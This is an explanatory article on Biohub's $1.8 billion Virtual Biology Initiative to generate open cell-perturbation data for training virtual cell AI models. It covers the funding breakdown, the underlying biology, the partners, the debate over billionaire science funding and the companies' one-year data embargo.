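# Biohub's $1.8 Billion Effort to Build Open Biology Data for AI

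## What was announced, and the biology needed to follow it

The Virtual Biology Initiative is a five-year programme to generate and coordinate open data about cells, so researchers can train artificial intelligence (AI) models to predict what a cell will do. Biohub, a nonprofit biomedical research organisation in Redwood City, California, launched it in April 2026. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, and his wife Priscilla Chan, a physician, founded Biohub and fund it.

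On 7 October 2026 Biohub announced that the programme had new partners and $1.8 billion in backing. The government partners are the US Department of Energy, which oversees the national laboratories and their supercomputers, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal agency for medical research. The corporate partners are Meta; Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind; and Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. Biohub's *International, cross-sector collaboration commits nearly $2 billion to build foundational data* (2026) calls the sum the largest coordinated commitment so far to "AI-ready" biological data, meaning data with common formats, identifiers and descriptions, so that a model can train on many datasets together. NIH (2026) published its own release the same morning in much the same words, but used "SI", for "super intelligence",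 where Biohub used "AI".

The partners want a model that predicts how a cell will respond to a change, such as a drug or a disabled gene. Biologists call such a model a virtual cell. If its predictions were accurate, a scientist could try thousands of changes on a computer and test only the few promising ones in the laboratory. In KSL's *US government, Google join Zuckerberg-backed Biohub in $1.8 billion push*, a Reuters report, Biohub's head of science, Alex Rives, said the work would normally take decades but the partners aim to do it in five years, with a first dataset in about a year. He said existing datasets cover hundreds of millions of cells, while an accurate model will need billions and eventually trillions. The data are to become public, though the companies that pay for them may use them first for a period.

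Several research institutions joined without a stated sum, among them the Broad Institute in Massachusetts and the Wellcome Sanger Institute in Britain, both of which worked on the Human Genome Project. The chip maker NVIDIA will help with computing infrastructure, software and expertise. Renaissance Philanthropy, an organisation that advises donors on science funding, is looking for more money for the effort.

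### How the $1.8 billion adds up

The total has four parts, and they differ in kind.

| Contributor | Amount | What it consists of |
|---|---|---|
| Biohub | $500 million | $400 million for new measuring technologies and data generation, $100 million for research outside Biohub |
| Department of Energy | More than $500 million over five years | Laboratory measurement, modelling and computation |
| NIH | More than $500 million | Datasets, repositories and knowledge bases that earlier federal spending paid for |
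| Meta, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs | $300 million together | Investment in measuring technologies and datasets |

These come to a little over $1.8 billion, which confirms that the $300 million is the three companies' combined share. Biohub said that they were "collectively" investing that amount, and Constantin (2026), in *Meta, Google DeepMind and the US back Biohub’s $1.8bn AI biology push*, also gives it as "$300M between them". If each company had pledged $300 million, the total would have been about $2.4 billion.

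The $1.8 billion includes $500 million that the US government had already spent before October to produce the data NIH will now contribute. NIH will coordinate those datasets and Biohub will help to standardise them, which may well be useful, since reformatting an old measurement costs far less than repeating it. But no laboratory will receive that $500 million, and without it the total is about $1.3 billion. NIH's own release gives no dollar figure for its part.

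Biohub's $500 million is funding for future work, but Biohub had already pledged it on 29 April, when it launched the programme (Biohub, 2026). Subtracting that as well leaves about $0.8 billion, which the partners first announced in October. Roughly $500 million of this comes from the Department of Energy and $300 million from the companies. Part of it will be provided as laboratory work and computing at the department's facilities, so Biohub will not receive the full $0.8 billion in cash.

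Some press coverage blurred these distinctions. *Biohub raises $1.8bn for its 'virtual biology' initiative* (2026), in the trade publication pharmaphorum, correctly notes that the backing is not all cash. But it also says NIH "will match" the Department of Energy's figure, which sounds like a second $500 million of new spending. The headline is also misleading, because Biohub contributed $500 million itself rather than raising it.

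The resources first announced in October may not all be new. The Department of Energy's share runs through the Genesis Mission, the US government programme to speed up science with AI. Skinner (2026) reported that in July 2026 the department announced 278 awards worth up to $5 billion under the mission, for work on 26 national science challenges. NIH aligns the joint effort with one of those challenges, Predicting Living Systems. Some of the department's $500 million may therefore come from money it had already set aside for the mission, so $0.8 billion is best treated as an upper estimate of the additional resources.

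Biohub's programme and the Department of Energy's contribution both run for five years. If the companies spend over the same period, the $0.8 billion comes to about $160 million a year, and the $1.3 billion that includes Biohub's pledge comes to about $260 million.

### Cells, genes, RNA and proteins

The human body consists of tens of trillions of cells. A typical cell is at most a few hundredths of a millimetre across, and a membrane separates its contents from its surroundings. Proteins, which are long chains of small chemical units that fold into particular shapes, carry out most of a cell's functions. Some speed up chemical reactions. Others pump substances through the membrane, pass on signals or hold the cell in shape.

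A gene is a stretch of a cell's DNA that carries the instructions for making a protein, or several variants of one. Humans have about 20,000 such genes. To use a gene, the cell first makes copies of it in RNA, a molecule that resembles DNA but usually lasts only for hours. Molecular machinery then reads each copy and assembles the protein. Because the copies are short-lived, the number present at a given moment is a fair guide to how heavily the cell is using the gene around then. Biologists call a gene with many RNA copies "active" and a gene with none "inactive".

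Nearly every cell in a person's body carries the same DNA. A liver cell and a nerve cell differ because they use different parts of it. Liver cells, for instance, make a protein called clotting factor IX and release it into the blood, where it helps stop bleeding. Nerve cells also have the factor IX gene but do not copy it into RNA.

This selective use of genes depends largely on transcription factors, proteins that attach to DNA near particular genes and raise or lower the rate of copying. One of them, HNF4A, is plentiful in the liver, where it attaches beside the factor IX gene, among many others, and promotes its copying. Some people inherit a small change in the DNA at that spot that makes HNF4A attach poorly, and they have a form of haemophilia even though their factor IX gene itself is intact. Cells also keep many of their unused genes in tightly wound stretches of DNA that transcription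 factors can hardly reach. Hormones, nutrients and contact with neighbouring cells adjust gene use from hour to hour.

Transcription factors are proteins, so they are encoded by genes, and other transcription factors control those genes. This forms a network with many loops. A change to one gene can affect hundreds of others, some within hours and some only after days. How far the change spreads depends on which parts of the network the cell was already using.

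The same treatment can therefore have opposite effects in two tissues. The breast cancer drug tamoxifen, for example, blocks the action of the hormone oestrogen in breast cells, which slows many breast tumours, but in the lining of the womb it partly mimics oestrogen and can encourage growth. Both tissues make the protein that tamoxifen attaches to, but the drug's effects differ because the other proteins around it differ. A model that predicted a cell's response without accounting for the type of cell would be of little use for developing drugs.

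### What happens when a gene is switched off in a liver cell

A perturbation is a deliberate change that an experimenter makes to a cell, such as adding a drug or a signalling protein, limiting a nutrient, or altering a gene. If a researcher grows liver cells in a dish and switches off the HNF4A gene in some of them, those cells stop making the HNF4A protein, and what remains of it gradually breaks down. Because HNF4A promotes copying of the factor IX gene, that copying slows. The same happens to many other genes that HNF4A supports. Some of those genes encode other transcription factors, so the genes that those factors regulate are affected too.

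To see the whole effect, the researcher needs to measure every gene at once, which is roughly what single-cell RNA sequencing does. It counts the RNA copies of each gene in individual cells. The result for one liver cell is a list of about 20,000 numbers, one for each gene, and a whole experiment produces a table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. Older methods ground up a piece of tissue and measured the mixture. A piece of liver contains immune and blood vessel cells as well as liver cells, so averaging over them can hide a change that affects only one type.

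The readings have limits that matter for training models. The method captures only a fraction of the RNA in each cell, so most entries in the table are zero. A zero may mean that the cell was not using the gene or that the method missed the few copies present. RNA counts are also an imperfect guide to protein amounts, and they don't show where proteins are in the cell or what shape the cell is. This is one reason the initiative will also pay for several kinds of imaging.

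A further limit is that the measurement destroys the cell, so a researcher cannot measure a liver cell, switch off HNF4A and then measure the same cell again. Instead, the researcher divides the cells into two groups, disables the gene in one and compares the groups. The data therefore show how a population of cells with the perturbation differs from a similar population without it, but not how any one cell changed.

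### What it means to train a model on such data

A virtual cell model, in its basic form, takes two inputs: readings from untreated cells of some type, and a label for the perturbation, such as "HNF4A switched off". Its output is a predicted reading for cells of that type after the perturbation. At the start of training the output is worthless. The researchers compare it with the reading that the laboratory actually obtained and compute an error. A simple choice is the average squared difference over all genes:

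error = (1/G) × Σ (predicted count − measured count)²

Here G is the number of genes, about 20,000, and the sum runs over all of them. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over many cell types and perturbations until the error stops falling.

A low error on the training data proves little, because a model with enough parameters can memorize the answers. Researchers therefore set some experiments aside for testing only, and their choice determines how hard the test is. The test is easy if they hold back some of the liver cells in which HNF4A was off and train on the rest. It is harder if they hold back every experiment on HNF4A, so that the model must predict the effect of disabling a gene that was never disabled in its training data. They can also train on HNF4A experiments in liver cells and test the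 model's prediction for HNF4A in a cell type with no perturbations in the training data.

Kidney cells are a good example for that last task because some of them also use HNF4A. In those cells, it helps switch on genes for transporters, the proteins that recover useful substances from the fluid that will become urine. The table shows the kind of data a researcher might have, with invented counts for three of the 20,000 genes.

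| Gene | Liver, untreated | Liver, HNF4A off | Kidney, untreated | Kidney, HNF4A off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clotting factor IX | 8 | 2 | 0 | ? |
| A kidney transporter | 0 | 0 | 12 | ? |
| Actin, part of the internal skeleton of nearly all cells | 40 | 41 | 38 | ? |

The changes in the liver cell are not enough to predict the changes in the kidney cell for every gene. Applying the same differences works well enough for actin: the liver count rose by 1, so the prediction for the kidney is 39. For factor IX it gives 0 − 6 = −6, and a cell cannot contain a negative number of molecules. Using ratios fixes this, because the liver kept a quarter of its factor IX copies and a quarter of zero is zero. Neither method works for the transporter gene. Its ratio is zero divided by zero, which has no value, and its difference is zero, which predicts no change. The true count would fall, because HNF4A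 supports that gene in the kidney. The liver data could not have revealed this, since liver cells in this example do not use the gene.

A model can do better only if its training data contain the missing information in some other form. Intestinal cells also use HNF4A and have many transporters, so an experiment on them might show the pattern. Experiments that disable other genes in kidney cells might show which genes rise and fall together in those cells. This is the practical argument for measuring many cell types, since data from another million liver cells would make the second column of the table more precise but add almost nothing to the last.

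The example also shows a weakness in the error formula. Switching off a single gene hardly changes the expression of most of the 20,000 genes, as with actin. A model that always predicted "no change" would therefore have a low average error while missing every effect that a biologist cares about.

### Cells at rest and cells that respond

Most existing cell data come from unperturbed cells. Researchers took tissue from a donor, separated the cells, and recorded each cell's activity. Collections of these readings, called cell atlases, show which cell types exist and which genes each type uses. In the example, atlases supply the columns for untreated cells.

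Even many of these readings may not be enough for a model to work out which genes affect which. Cells vary even when nobody interferes with them, and among resting liver cells, those with more HNF4A RNA may tend to have more factor IX RNA. HNF4A does promote the copying of the factor IX gene, but the same pattern could appear if a third gene drove both or if the influence ran the other way. If HNF4A is the cause, switching it off lowers factor IX, but if a third gene drives both, factor IX stays the same. More resting cells would measure the correlation more precisely without deciding between these two explanations, whereas a single well-run perturbation experiment could decide between them.

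Resting data don't record cause and effect, but they still help with prediction. They establish the starting point, which matters a great deal, as in the kidney transporter example. They also narrow the candidates, because two genes that never vary together in any tissue are less likely to have a strong direct link. And they are easier to obtain from human tissue, where deliberate experiments are often impossible.

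*AI企业向生物学研究链条上游延伸* (2026), an article in China's Science and Technology Daily (科技日报), describes existing data as mostly accounts of genes, proteins and cell states. Systematic records of how cells change under different interventions are comparatively few, and they are scattered across separate experiments and databases without a common standard. NIH cites the same shortage as its reason for joining, saying that training these models requires measurements of responses in many more cell types and conditions than anyone has studied.

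The idea of a model that combines both sorts of data is older than Biohub's programme. Bunne, Roohani and colleagues set it out in *How to build the virtual cell with artificial intelligence*, published in *Cell* in December 2024. They envisaged models that simulate molecules, cells and whole tissues in many different states and guide the choice of experiments, a broader goal than predicting RNA counts.

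State, a model that the nonprofit Arc Institute in California released in June 2025, is a working example on a smaller scale, with a separate component for each of the two sorts of data. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Arc Institute Virtual Cell AI* (2026), an article on an investment website, Arc trained one component on 167 million cells at rest to turn a cell's reading into a compact numerical summary. It trained the other on more than 100 million perturbed cells to predict how that summary shifts when a researcher lowers a gene's activity or adds a drug. State makes predictions for sets of cells rather than single cells, which suits a measurement that can compare only populations. Arc, the model's developer, claims that the predictions carry over to kinds of cells for which the model had no perturbation data, the same task as going from liver to kidney.

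The 100 million perturbed cells came from only 70 cell lines. A cell line is a population of cells that keeps multiplying in the laboratory. It is often derived from a tumour and can differ considerably from the original healthy tissue. A dataset can therefore contain an enormous number of cells but cover only a small share of the situations a doctor or drug developer would ask about.

Experiments alone cannot fill that gap. If the body has some 400 types of cell, a low estimate by current standards, switching off each of 20,000 genes in each type would take 8 million experiments. Many diseases and treatments involve more than one gene, and there are about 200 million pairs of genes to test in each cell type. Testing different doses and times would multiply the number again. A virtual cell is meant to predict most of these results from the small part that laboratories can measure.

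Researchers then have to decide which part to measure. Jin Xin, deputy director of the research institute of the Chinese genomics company BGI in Shenzhen, told 科技日报 that this is where Biohub's approach differs from earlier uses of AI in drug research, which mostly trained models on existing data. Under the newer approach, researchers design experiments to produce the data a model needs, train it on the results, and use its predictions to choose the next round. In the example, if the model made a poor prediction for the kidney transporter, researchers would have a reason to switch off HNF4A in kidney cells next, before doing more experiments on liver cells.

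## Biohub's own $500 million

Biohub made its pledge five months before the US government and the companies joined, so it had largely designed the programme they joined. The organisation grew out of the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), which Zuckerberg and Chan founded in 2015 to manage their giving. In September 2016 they pledged $3 billion over ten years for research, aiming to cure, prevent or manage all disease by the end of the century. The pledge included $600 million for the first Biohub, a San Francisco laboratory that brought together scientists from three nearby universities. Biohub later added institutes in Chicago and New York and an imaging institute in Redwood City.

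CZI funded schools, immigration reform and diversity programmes as well as science. The Associated Press report *Mark Zuckerberg, Priscilla Chan shift philanthropy focus to how AI can accelerate science* (Ortutay, 2025) puts the couple's donations to basic science since 2016 at $4 billion, excluding the running costs of a large computer cluster. Singh (2026), writing for Reuters, puts their commitments to charity of all kinds since 2015 at more than $7 billion. The two figures measure slightly different things, but science seems to have received more than half of the money.

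### The turn to AI in November 2025

On 6 November 2025 Zuckerberg and Chan made Biohub their main philanthropy. In *An update from our founders*, they promised it "the vast majority of our resources" and turned CZI into a support organisation for their projects. Zuckerberg had explained the choice at an event the evening before. According to Ortutay, he said the couple had looked at how others fund science and decided they could do the most good by building tools, through projects lasting 10 to 15 years.

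Biohub (2025) set four goals that day: an AI model of the cell, better imaging, instruments that track inflammation as it happens, and ways to reprogram the immune system against disease. The first two are closest to the Virtual Biology Initiative's later work.

Biohub also absorbed EvolutionaryScale, a company that builds AI models of proteins. Axios' *Zuckerberg and Chan bet AI can cure all disease* reported that CZI bought the company for an undisclosed price and that its 50 employees would move to Biohub. Alex Rives, EvolutionaryScale's co-founder and chief scientist, became Biohub's head of science, in charge of laboratory research, data and AI. Rives, a computer scientist, had previously worked on protein models at Meta. He kept his posts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the Broad Institute, which became one of the initiative's partners the following April.

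Biohub planned to expand its computing tenfold by 2028, to 10,000 GPUs, the chips used to train most AI models. This implies that it had about 1,000 at the time. Biohub said its operating budget was about $1 billion a year.

Spread over five years, the $500 million Biohub pledged in April is $100 million a year, or a tenth of what it already planned to spend. The money may therefore come mostly from the existing budget. The $100 million for outside research comes to $20 million a year over the same period, about 2% of the annual budget.

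### What Biohub promised in April 2026

The $400 million that stays inside Biohub will fund new technology and data generation in Biohub's own laboratories. The technology consists of cryo-electron tomography, which images frozen cells from many angles to reconstruct their interior in three dimensions; microscopes that can follow millions of cells in living tissue; and tools for engineering molecules, cells and tissues. The launch announcement does not divide the sum between technology and data generation, and in October Biohub described the whole $400 million as support for new technologies. It is unclear how much will pay for measurements that a model can train on, rather than for the machines that make them.

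Biohub promised in April to make the data it generates "open and freely available" to scientists everywhere. The promise sets no deadline for release and does not bind the partner institutions, although several of them, including the Broad and Sanger institutes, declared their own commitment to open data in the same announcement. A delay appeared in October for data that companies pay for. Constantin reports that these commercial funders will have exclusive access to the data for a year.

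Biohub had accepted a similar arrangement before the launch. In January 2026, it agreed to jointly fund a dataset of more than 120 million cells with the Arc Institute and Tahoe Therapeutics, a Californian company that measures how cells respond to drugs. The Arc Institute said the three would first share the data among themselves and "ultimately" release it to everyone, again without a date.

The $100 million for outside research is meant to start a larger effort, which Biohub has never suggested it could fund alone. Rives told Axios (*Zuckerberg-backed Biohub bets $500M on AI biology*) that he hoped other funders would contribute. In the Reuters report that KSL carried in October, he said Biohub would approach pharmaceutical companies and philanthropies next.

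### How the outside money reaches laboratories

Biohub has published little about how it will distribute the $100 million, but its other grants suggest how it might. It usually issues an open call on a defined subject, and scientists at universities and research institutes apply. Biohub's *Accelerating Cryo-ET Through Improved Vitrification and Monitoring* (2026), a call from May, offers two-year grants for better ways to prepare samples for cryo-electron tomography. Vitrification means freezing a cell so fast that its water turns to glass instead of forming ice crystals, which would damage the structures researchers want to see. Results currently vary from sample to sample. The subject fits the initiative closely, so the grants may come from the $100 million, but they could equally belong to the imaging programmes that Biohub ran before the launch.

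These calls have fairly standard conditions. Biohub accepts applications from any country, subject to American sanctions law. It can ask for budget changes before making an award, and it alone decides who is eligible. Employees of Meta, CZI and Biohub may not apply, which prevents the most obvious conflict of interest. An earlier call from the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, which closed in November 2025, had nearly the same rules. It also let company scientists join a project, as long as none of the money went to them or their work.

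No grant can yet be confidently traced to the $100 million. In early November 2026, six months after the launch, the dozen most recent items on Biohub's news page included no awards from it. Six months is not long to set up a grant programme, call for applications and review them. But Rives expects a first dataset by about October 2027, so a laboratory funded in spring 2027 would have only months to contribute. The first dataset will probably come from Biohub's own laboratories or from projects already under way, such as the Billion Cells Project, a Biohub effort that began in 2025 and coordinates work at universities in several countries.

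### The partners, and what they have committed

The research institutions that joined in April committed to much less than Biohub did. Biohub described them as organisations that "have plans to partner" in the effort, and the announcement gives no sum of money for any of them. The table lists what each was to contribute and whether Biohub named it again in October.

| Organisation | Contribution described in April | Named in October? |
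|---|---|---|
| Allen Institute, a research nonprofit in Seattle | Large datasets, biological models and research tools | Yes |
| Arc Institute | Its existing work on virtual cells; no specific contribution | No |
| Broad Institute | Experience with single-cell and perturbation methods that its scientists helped to invent | Yes |
| Gladstone Institutes, a research nonprofit in San Francisco | Not yet a partner | Yes |
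| Human Cell Atlas, a consortium that maps all human cell types | Maps in two and three dimensions, and shared methods for combining data | Yes |
| Human Protein Atlas, a Swedish-based programme that maps human proteins | Protein measurements and images | Yes |
| Wellcome Sanger Institute | Expertise in genomics | Yes |
| NVIDIA | Computing infrastructure, software and technical expertise | Yes |
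| Renaissance Philanthropy | Finding further funders | Yes |

The Allen Institute comes closest to a firm commitment, because the announcement says it "will contribute" datasets, though not which ones or when. NVIDIA's role continues earlier work. Biohub's *CZI and NVIDIA accelerate virtual cell model development for scientific discovery* (2025) describes a collaboration to process petabytes (millions of gigabytes) of data from billions of observations of cells. NVIDIA also sells the chips that virtual cell research needs, so it has a commercial reason to help.

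In April and again in October, Biohub described the institutions as "committed to working together", partly through "independent efforts". Because these efforts are independent, it is hard to judge what the initiative adds. The Human Protein Atlas began in 2003 and the Human Cell Atlas in 2016, and both had plans for their next phase. If they carry out those plans with money they would have had anyway, the initiative will contribute by making the results compatible. Biohub intends to build shared standards, common identifiers and a single point of access, which could be very useful to anyone trying to train one model on all of the data.

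It is unclear whether the Arc Institute is still taking part. Arc featured prominently in April, when its co-founder Patrick Hsu supplied a statement of support. Another co-founder, Patrick Collison, had appeared on stage with Zuckerberg and Chan the previous November. The October announcement omits Arc without explanation. Arc may have withdrawn, or it may never have turned its plans into an agreement. It has its own virtual cell programme, which includes the State model, and is to some extent a rival of Biohub. Arc and Biohub are funding a dataset with Tahoe, but they agreed to that separately, before the initiative existed, so it does not show whether Arc is still involved in the initiative. For now it is safer not to count Arc as a partner.

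### Should technology billionaires pay for this?

Biohub is one of several large science funders whose money comes from the technology industry. *How Tech Billionaires Are Disrupting Biomedical Science*, a *Nature* feature (Ledford, 2026), also describes Altos Labs, an ageing research company that started in 2022 with $3 billion from investors including Jeff Bezos, and the OpenAI Foundation, which has pledged $25 billion for health, cures for disease and resilience to AI. Such money is still a small part of research funding. Philanthropies and other nonprofits supported about $25 billion of American research and development in 2024, roughly 11% of the total by the estimate Ledford cites.

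Supporters say these donors will pay for work that takes longer than an ordinary grant allows. A standard NIH research grant runs for up to five years and must then compete for renewal, which discourages scientists from starting on an instrument that may take fifteen. Biohub has publicised an ultrabright laser that helps electron microscopes show smaller proteins, and the magazine *C&EN* described the laser as 15 years in the making. This is the kind of project Zuckerberg had in mind, but the work must have begun about 2011, before Biohub existed, so someone else supported its early years. The Virtual Biology Initiative has a five-year plan, so the argument for patient funding applies better to Biohub's instruments than to the dataset.

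The argument from shared resources fits the dataset well. A laboratory that spent years measuring cell types for others would do all the work and make few of the discoveries that scientists' careers depend on. Few drug companies would pay for data that their competitors could use. In the April announcement, Jonathan Weissman, a biologist at MIT and the Whitehead Institute, praised Biohub for supporting separate groups in the Billion Cells Project and turning their work into a resource for the whole field. He knows how the project works, but he is not impartial, because MIT takes part in it.

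A government could also pay for such a resource. Public agencies and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, paid for most of the Human Genome Project, which Biohub cites as a model. But a private donor can more easily move first on an uncertain bet. Rives told Axios that nobody yet knows how quickly predictions about cells improve as the data grow, and a public agency might struggle to justify spending hundreds of millions of dollars given that uncertainty. Biohub committed the money in April, and the Department of Energy followed in October.

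Ortutay notes that the couple increased their commitment to science as the Trump administration cut billions of dollars from research and public health. *The Problem with Billionaire Science* (*Scientific American*, 2025) accepts that science may have to rely more on wealthy patrons but warns that their projects do not always succeed.

Critics object first to the lack of accountability. "In philanthropy, no one gets elected," Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford University, told Ledford, and the public cannot hold donors to account. Congress sets the NIH's budget and can question its director, and panels of outside scientists score the proposals it receives. Biohub, a registered charity, must publish tax returns, but its founders decide its purpose.

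In 2025 CZI stopped funding work on diversity and immigration, which the Trump administration opposed, although the couple say their shift towards science began long before the 2024 election. Axios reported that a free school Chan had opened in East Palo Alto, California, which also gave families health care and counselling, would close in the summer of 2026. Biology gained from these decisions, but a later change of mind could hurt it just as quickly. A dataset that stopped growing halfway through a five-year plan would be worth much less than a complete one.

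The other main criticism is that donors favour the technology that made them rich, and Ledford writes that many programmes encourage its use. Biohub fits this description because its co-founder runs one of the largest AI companies, its head of science used to work there, and that company is now one of the initiative's funders. At the November 2025 event, Zuckerberg described biologists who thought his goal wildly ambitious and AI researchers who thought it too modest, and added, "I do think the AI folks are gradually winning."

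This criticism is weaker against open data than against AI models. Ledford describes the $500 million as money for predictive AI models, but Biohub says the money pays for instruments, measurements and outside research. A biologist who expects virtual cells to fail could still use a public record of what happens when each gene is switched off in kidney cells. The founders' preference matters more in deciding what to measure. Training a model requires enormous numbers of uniform measurements, and money spent on those cannot go to a slow study of one disease. According to Axios, Chan said at the November 2025 event that Biohub deliberately avoids choosing a disease so that its tools can help every scientist. In Ledford's feature, the historian Eric John Abrahamson of Johns Hopkins University says that Andrew Carnegie and John D. Rockefeller mostly tried to make universities strong, while today's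 donors tend to want a particular result. Biohub fits the newer pattern, since it keeps four-fifths of the $500 million in house.

Both criticisms became more serious in October, when public agencies joined a programme that a private organisation had designed. *Can Philanthropy Save Public Science?*, an essay from CSPO, a science policy centre at Arizona State University, asks when a donor's help strengthens government and when it becomes "private steering of public institutions". Biohub will help set the format in which NIH datasets reach AI developers, and more than $500 million of the Department of Energy's spending will go towards a goal that Biohub set out first. The agencies chose to take part and remain answerable to Congress for their own shares. Biohub could easily answer some of the criticism of its share by publishing who receives the $100 million, who reviewed the applications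 and how they chose.

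## The $300 million from Meta, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs

Meta, Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs supply about a sixth of the $1.8 billion. Biohub lets commercial funders use the data they pay for before anyone else can, so some of the data will not be open at first. Whether this arrangement is good for the public depends partly on what the companies promised, and they have disclosed little about that.

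### What the companies committed

Biohub's October announcement covers the companies' $300 million in one sentence. The money is for technologies and "multi-modal" datasets, which combine several kinds of measurement, such as gene activity and microscope images. The announcement does not state how much each company is contributing, so one could be paying most of it.

There is no public payment schedule. Spread evenly over five years, the $300 million comes to $60 million a year, or $20 million from each company. Early payments would help the project more than late ones, since instruments take time to build and Rives wants a first dataset within about a year.

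It is also unclear how much of the $300 million is cash. Google rents out computing and Meta owns a lot of it, so either could contribute computer time instead of money. That would help Biohub train models, but it would not pay for the chemicals, instruments and technicians that the measurements require. If a company valued its computer time at the price it charges customers, the contribution would also cost it less than the stated amount.

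The companies may also have a say in which experiments Biohub runs. Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, called the company a "founding member" of the initiative, although it joined five months after the launch. The title suggests a formal role, but Biohub has not described any rights that come with it. Such rights would matter because switching off every gene in every type of cell would take millions of experiments, and Biohub can afford only a fraction of them. Isomorphic's drug projects are in cancer and immune disease, so given a choice, it would presumably ask for tumour and immune cells before others, such as kidney cells.

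### What each company stands to gain

Isomorphic has the most direct commercial interest. It grew out of Google DeepMind in 2021 to build a drug business on AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins. Its main asset is IsoDDE, a proprietary set of models for designing drug molecules and predicting their properties. In May, BioCentury's *Isomorphic aims to scale new predictive AI model with $2.1B* (2026) reported a $2.1 billion round, one of the largest venture rounds in biotechnology. On 17 November, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another $5 billion. If the three contributors split the $300 million equally, Isomorphic's share would be less than 2% of those two rounds combined.

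At the time of the November round, Isomorphic was still preparing its first drugs for clinical trials. A system like IsoDDE can help find a molecule that attaches firmly to a chosen protein. It is less useful for choosing the protein or predicting how the rest of the cell will respond. Even a perfect model of how tamoxifen attaches to its target would not explain the drug's opposite effects in the breast and the womb. Perturbation data could help with this. Isomorphic's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, said the new capital would go partly towards "building foundational biology models" and a better understanding of disease, aims that closely match the initiative's purpose.

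The head start might also benefit companies that have paid Biohub nothing. Isomorphic designs drugs for other companies as well as for itself. Scrip's *Lilly And Novartis Are First Pharma Partners For Alphabet’s Isomorphic* put the potential value of its first two deals at nearly $3 billion, and on 19 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced a research collaboration with MSD (known as Merck in the United States). If Isomorphic is allowed to use embargoed data in its work for partners, they will benefit from the data too. Rives plans to ask pharmaceutical companies for money next, and some may hesitate to pay for something they can already get through Isomorphic.

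Google DeepMind has been building models of gene activity. AlphaGenome, which it released in June 2025, predicts how a change in DNA alters the activity of nearby genes. In October 2025, researchers from Google DeepMind and Yale University described C2S-Scale, a language model that treats a cell's list of active genes like a sentence. They used it to look for a drug that would make tumour cells more visible to the immune system, but only where a weak immune signal was already present. The model predicted that silmitasertib, an experimental cancer drug, would do this, and laboratory tests on human cells supported the prediction. This was a single success that the researchers chose to publicise. To make such predictions routinely, Google DeepMind would need many more records of how different cells respond to different drugs, which the initiative is supposed to produce.

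Meta's motive is harder to identify. It has no drug business, and in 2023 it disbanded the team behind ESM, a family of protein models. Rives had led that work, EvolutionaryScale continued it, and Biohub's current protein models still carry the ESM name. Meta still does some open science in a neighbouring field. In 2025, it and partners including a Department of Energy laboratory released more than 100 million calculations of molecular properties. Data on cells could likewise make Meta's AI models more useful to scientists and help it recruit researchers. Still, Meta gave up its protein group to concentrate on commercial products, so its funding of cell biology would be surprising if its chief executive had not founded Biohub.

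All three companies can gain even though the data will eventually reach their competitors. Jin Xin of BGI told 科技日报 that as good data become open, companies will compete less on owning a particular dataset or algorithm. He expects the advantage to go to those that can combine data production, general models, laboratory tests and clinical development. That would favor Alphabet's companies, which have the computing power and the model builders, and Isomorphic also has partners that know how to run trials.

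### Two corporate groups, one of them close to Biohub

The $300 million comes from three companies but only two corporate groups, Meta and Alphabet. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind and launched Isomorphic as a subsidiary. Isomorphic has since taken money from many outside investors, but Alphabet made a further "significant investment" in November, and two of the other investors in that round, GV and CapitalG, are Alphabet's own investment funds. Hassabis has also run Google DeepMind and Isomorphic at the same time, according to NBC Philadelphia's *Inside Isomorphic Labs, the secretive AI life sciences startup*.

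Meta has close ties to Biohub. Zuckerberg, who co-founded Biohub, is Meta's chairman and chief executive, and he controls about 60% of the shareholder votes through shares that carry ten votes each. 杨 (2026) notes in *Biohub牵头打造AI制药数据基建，规模增至18亿美元*, on the Chinese technology site DoNews, that Biohub is a nonprofit independent of Meta, but that Meta is investing in the project and has provided some of Biohub's AI technology and staff. If the three companies split the $300 million equally, a third of the $1.8 billion would come from organisations that Zuckerberg leads or funds, with $100 million from Meta and $500 million from Biohub.

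Biohub also depends on Meta's success. Zuckerberg and Chan have pledged to give away 99% of their Meta shares over their lifetimes, according to a Reuters report that KSL carried in May 2026. Biohub is now their main philanthropy, and a fall in Meta's share price would leave them with less to give.

The embargo makes these ties a practical conflict of interest. Meta benefits from a long period of exclusive use, wide rights over the data and a low price, while the opposite terms would better serve Biohub's public purpose. Zuckerberg has influence on both sides of the negotiation. American tax law forbids charities to operate for the private benefit of their insiders. Its rules on dealings with insiders also cover companies in which insiders hold more than 35% of the votes, which probably includes Meta. An insider may still do business with a charity at a fair price, but a year's head start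 on cell data has no market price, and outsiders can't judge whether Meta is paying enough without seeing the contract.

Meta's other shareholders might object instead that their company is giving money to its founder's charity. Exclusive access helps answer that objection because Meta gets something for its money. An outright gift would have been better for open science but harder for Meta to justify.

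Alphabet competes with Meta in AI and would have had little reason to accept worse terms than Meta's, so Biohub is less likely to have favoured Meta over the other funders. Alphabet's involvement doesn't protect university scientists, though, since all three companies benefit if outsiders wait longer. Biohub could publish its agreements with the companies and keep Zuckerberg out of decisions about Meta's terms, but the October announcement mentions neither step.

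### One year of exclusive use

Biohub's announcement does not mention the embargo. Rives disclosed it in interviews the same day. In the Reuters report on KSL, he said that commercial funders have "embargo periods" in which they can work on the data before it becomes public, but he did not say how long these last. According to Constantin, he told Axios that the period is one year. Government-funded work will have no embargo.

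The reports differ on which data the companies will have to themselves. Constantin writes that commercial funders get a year of exclusive access to "the data". Science and Technology Daily, also drawing on Axios, limits the exclusive right to data that the companies helped to develop. The narrower version is more plausible, because Biohub could hardly give Meta exclusive use of measurements that the Department of Energy paid for. But it is unclear whether that version includes data from an experiment for which a company paid only a tenth of the cost, or from one that Biohub funded itself using a company's method. If it includes either, the exclusive right could cover much more than $300 million worth of work.

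Rives expects the first dataset around October 2027. The public would get it around October 2028 if companies paid for it, but could get it in 2027 if Biohub paid for it alone, since there would be no commercial funder to wait for. Companies still paying for measurements in autumn 2031, at the end of the five years, could keep the last of them private until autumn 2032.

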